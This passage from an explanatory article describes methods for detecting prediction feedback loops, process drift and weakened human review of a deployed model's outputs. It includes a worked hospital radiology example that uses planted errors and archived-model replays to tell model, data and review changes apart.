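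Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed the CheckerBoard method to separate them. It needs a stream of cases with known correct answers and at least one numerical feature. For a bank, it could work like this:

1. Divide applicants into income bands. Approve everyone in alternate bands and reject everyone else, whatever the model predicts. After 1,000 applications, swap the decisions, and keep swapping.
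2. In each period, compare the first 100 applications with the last 100. Calculate how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed.
3. After many periods, test whether the two sets of changes differ. If they do, the decisions probably influenced who applied.

Swapping identifies the cause because an outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the bank does. In simulations with 100,000 cases, the method detected strong feedback reliably and weak feedback less often. Longer periods helped because the feedback had more time to build up. The method falsely detected feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, which the researchers consider low, although the significance level was only 1%.

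ADWIN, the detector that chooses its own window, outperformed CheckerBoard when paired with a model that caused feedback, but it could not identify the cause. A detector based on the model's errors missed the feedback entirely, because feedback can leave errors unchanged or reduce them. CheckerBoard failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It can also wrongly flag an outside change as feedback if a group of applicants moves from one income band to another within a period.

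The researchers added the feedback to all their data artificially, so the method hasn't been shown to work in a real organization. It also requires deliberate mistakes, which are tolerable when a shop recommends clothes but not when a hospital diagnoses pneumonia.

### Finding changes in event logs

None of these tests directly shows how people work. Process mining comes closer by reconstructing the steps of a process from event logs, which record what happened in each case and when. It can detect drift in the order and timing of people's actions, much as input-drift detection does for the model's inputs. If radiologists used to open the score first for 10% of X-rays and now do so for 80%, the population stability index is 2.5, ten times the usual threshold for a large change.

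In *How do I update my model?*, Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) note that business processes undergo concept drift when laws, technology or organizational structures change. Smaller causes, such as new staff or holidays, can produce variation too subtle for drift detectors to pick up. Their experiments compared ways of updating models that predict how a case will end. Models that were never updated performed poorly, while full retraining and continuous updating worked best. This suggests that changes in work affect prediction, but Rizzi and colleagues did not test whether event logs can be used to detect weaker review. Continuous updating could hide weaker review, because the model would be trained on the new way of working as if it were normal.

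An event log also can't show how closely a radiologist looks at an image, since the radiologist may open it first and barely look at it. The log may also change because a new version of the viewer records clicks differently. The hospital should therefore treat a change in the log as a reason to plant errors, not as a measurement of the catch rate.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the hospital starts with a model error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 90%. It has an archived copy of the model and correct labels for samples of old and new cases, and the three columns of error rates depend on those labels. All figures are invented, and corrections are per 10,000 cases.

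| What has changed | Current model, stored cases | Archived model, current cases | Current model, current cases | Planted errors caught | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 2% | 90% | 180 |
| Vendor's model | 3% | 2% | 3% | 90% | 270 |
| Data | 2% | 3% | 3% | 90% | 270 |
| Review | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 120 |
| Vendor's model and review | 3% | 2% | 3% | 60% | 180 |
| Data and review | 2% | 3% | 3% | 60% | 180 |
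| Vendor's model and data, failing only together | 2% | 2% | 3% | 90% | 270 |

The number of corrections looks normal in two of the combinations, but the share of planted errors that radiologists catch shows that review has weakened. That share also makes it possible to estimate the model's errors from the corrections. If radiologists catch 60% of planted errors and make 180 corrections, the model made about 300 errors, not 200. If real errors are harder to catch than planted ones, it made even more.

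In the last row, the updated model handles old images well and the archived model handles new images well, but the updated model fails on images from a new scanner. Neither replay shows this failure, which appears only in the current model's results on current cases. Without the archived model, the hospital could mistake the failure for a simple change in the data.

Small samples can also make a model change look like a practice change. About 32 planted errors in each round give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the model's error rate from 2% to 3%, a hospital needs about 3,800 labeled cases from each period. A hospital that tests only a few hundred cases could therefore detect the weaker review, miss the worse model and attribute the whole decline to its radiologists. Replays can require fewer cases because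 both model versions are tested on the same ones. If an update makes 15 new errors in 1,000 stored cases and corrects 5 old ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Even with large samples, several explanations can fit the same row. A data change could mean different patients, a new scanner or later charting. The hospital can check for later charting by comparing the times nurses took readings with the times they entered them. A lower catch rate could mean that radiologists trust the model too much, have lost skill or have too many cases to review.

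The table also can't show whether one change caused the other. If the model began sending more cases to review in March and the catch rate fell in April, workload is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't prove it. To test this, the hospital could give a random half of its radiologists a lighter queue for a few weeks and plant the same mix of errors in both groups' cases. If the catch rate recovered only in the lighter-queue group, workload would be at least part of the cause.
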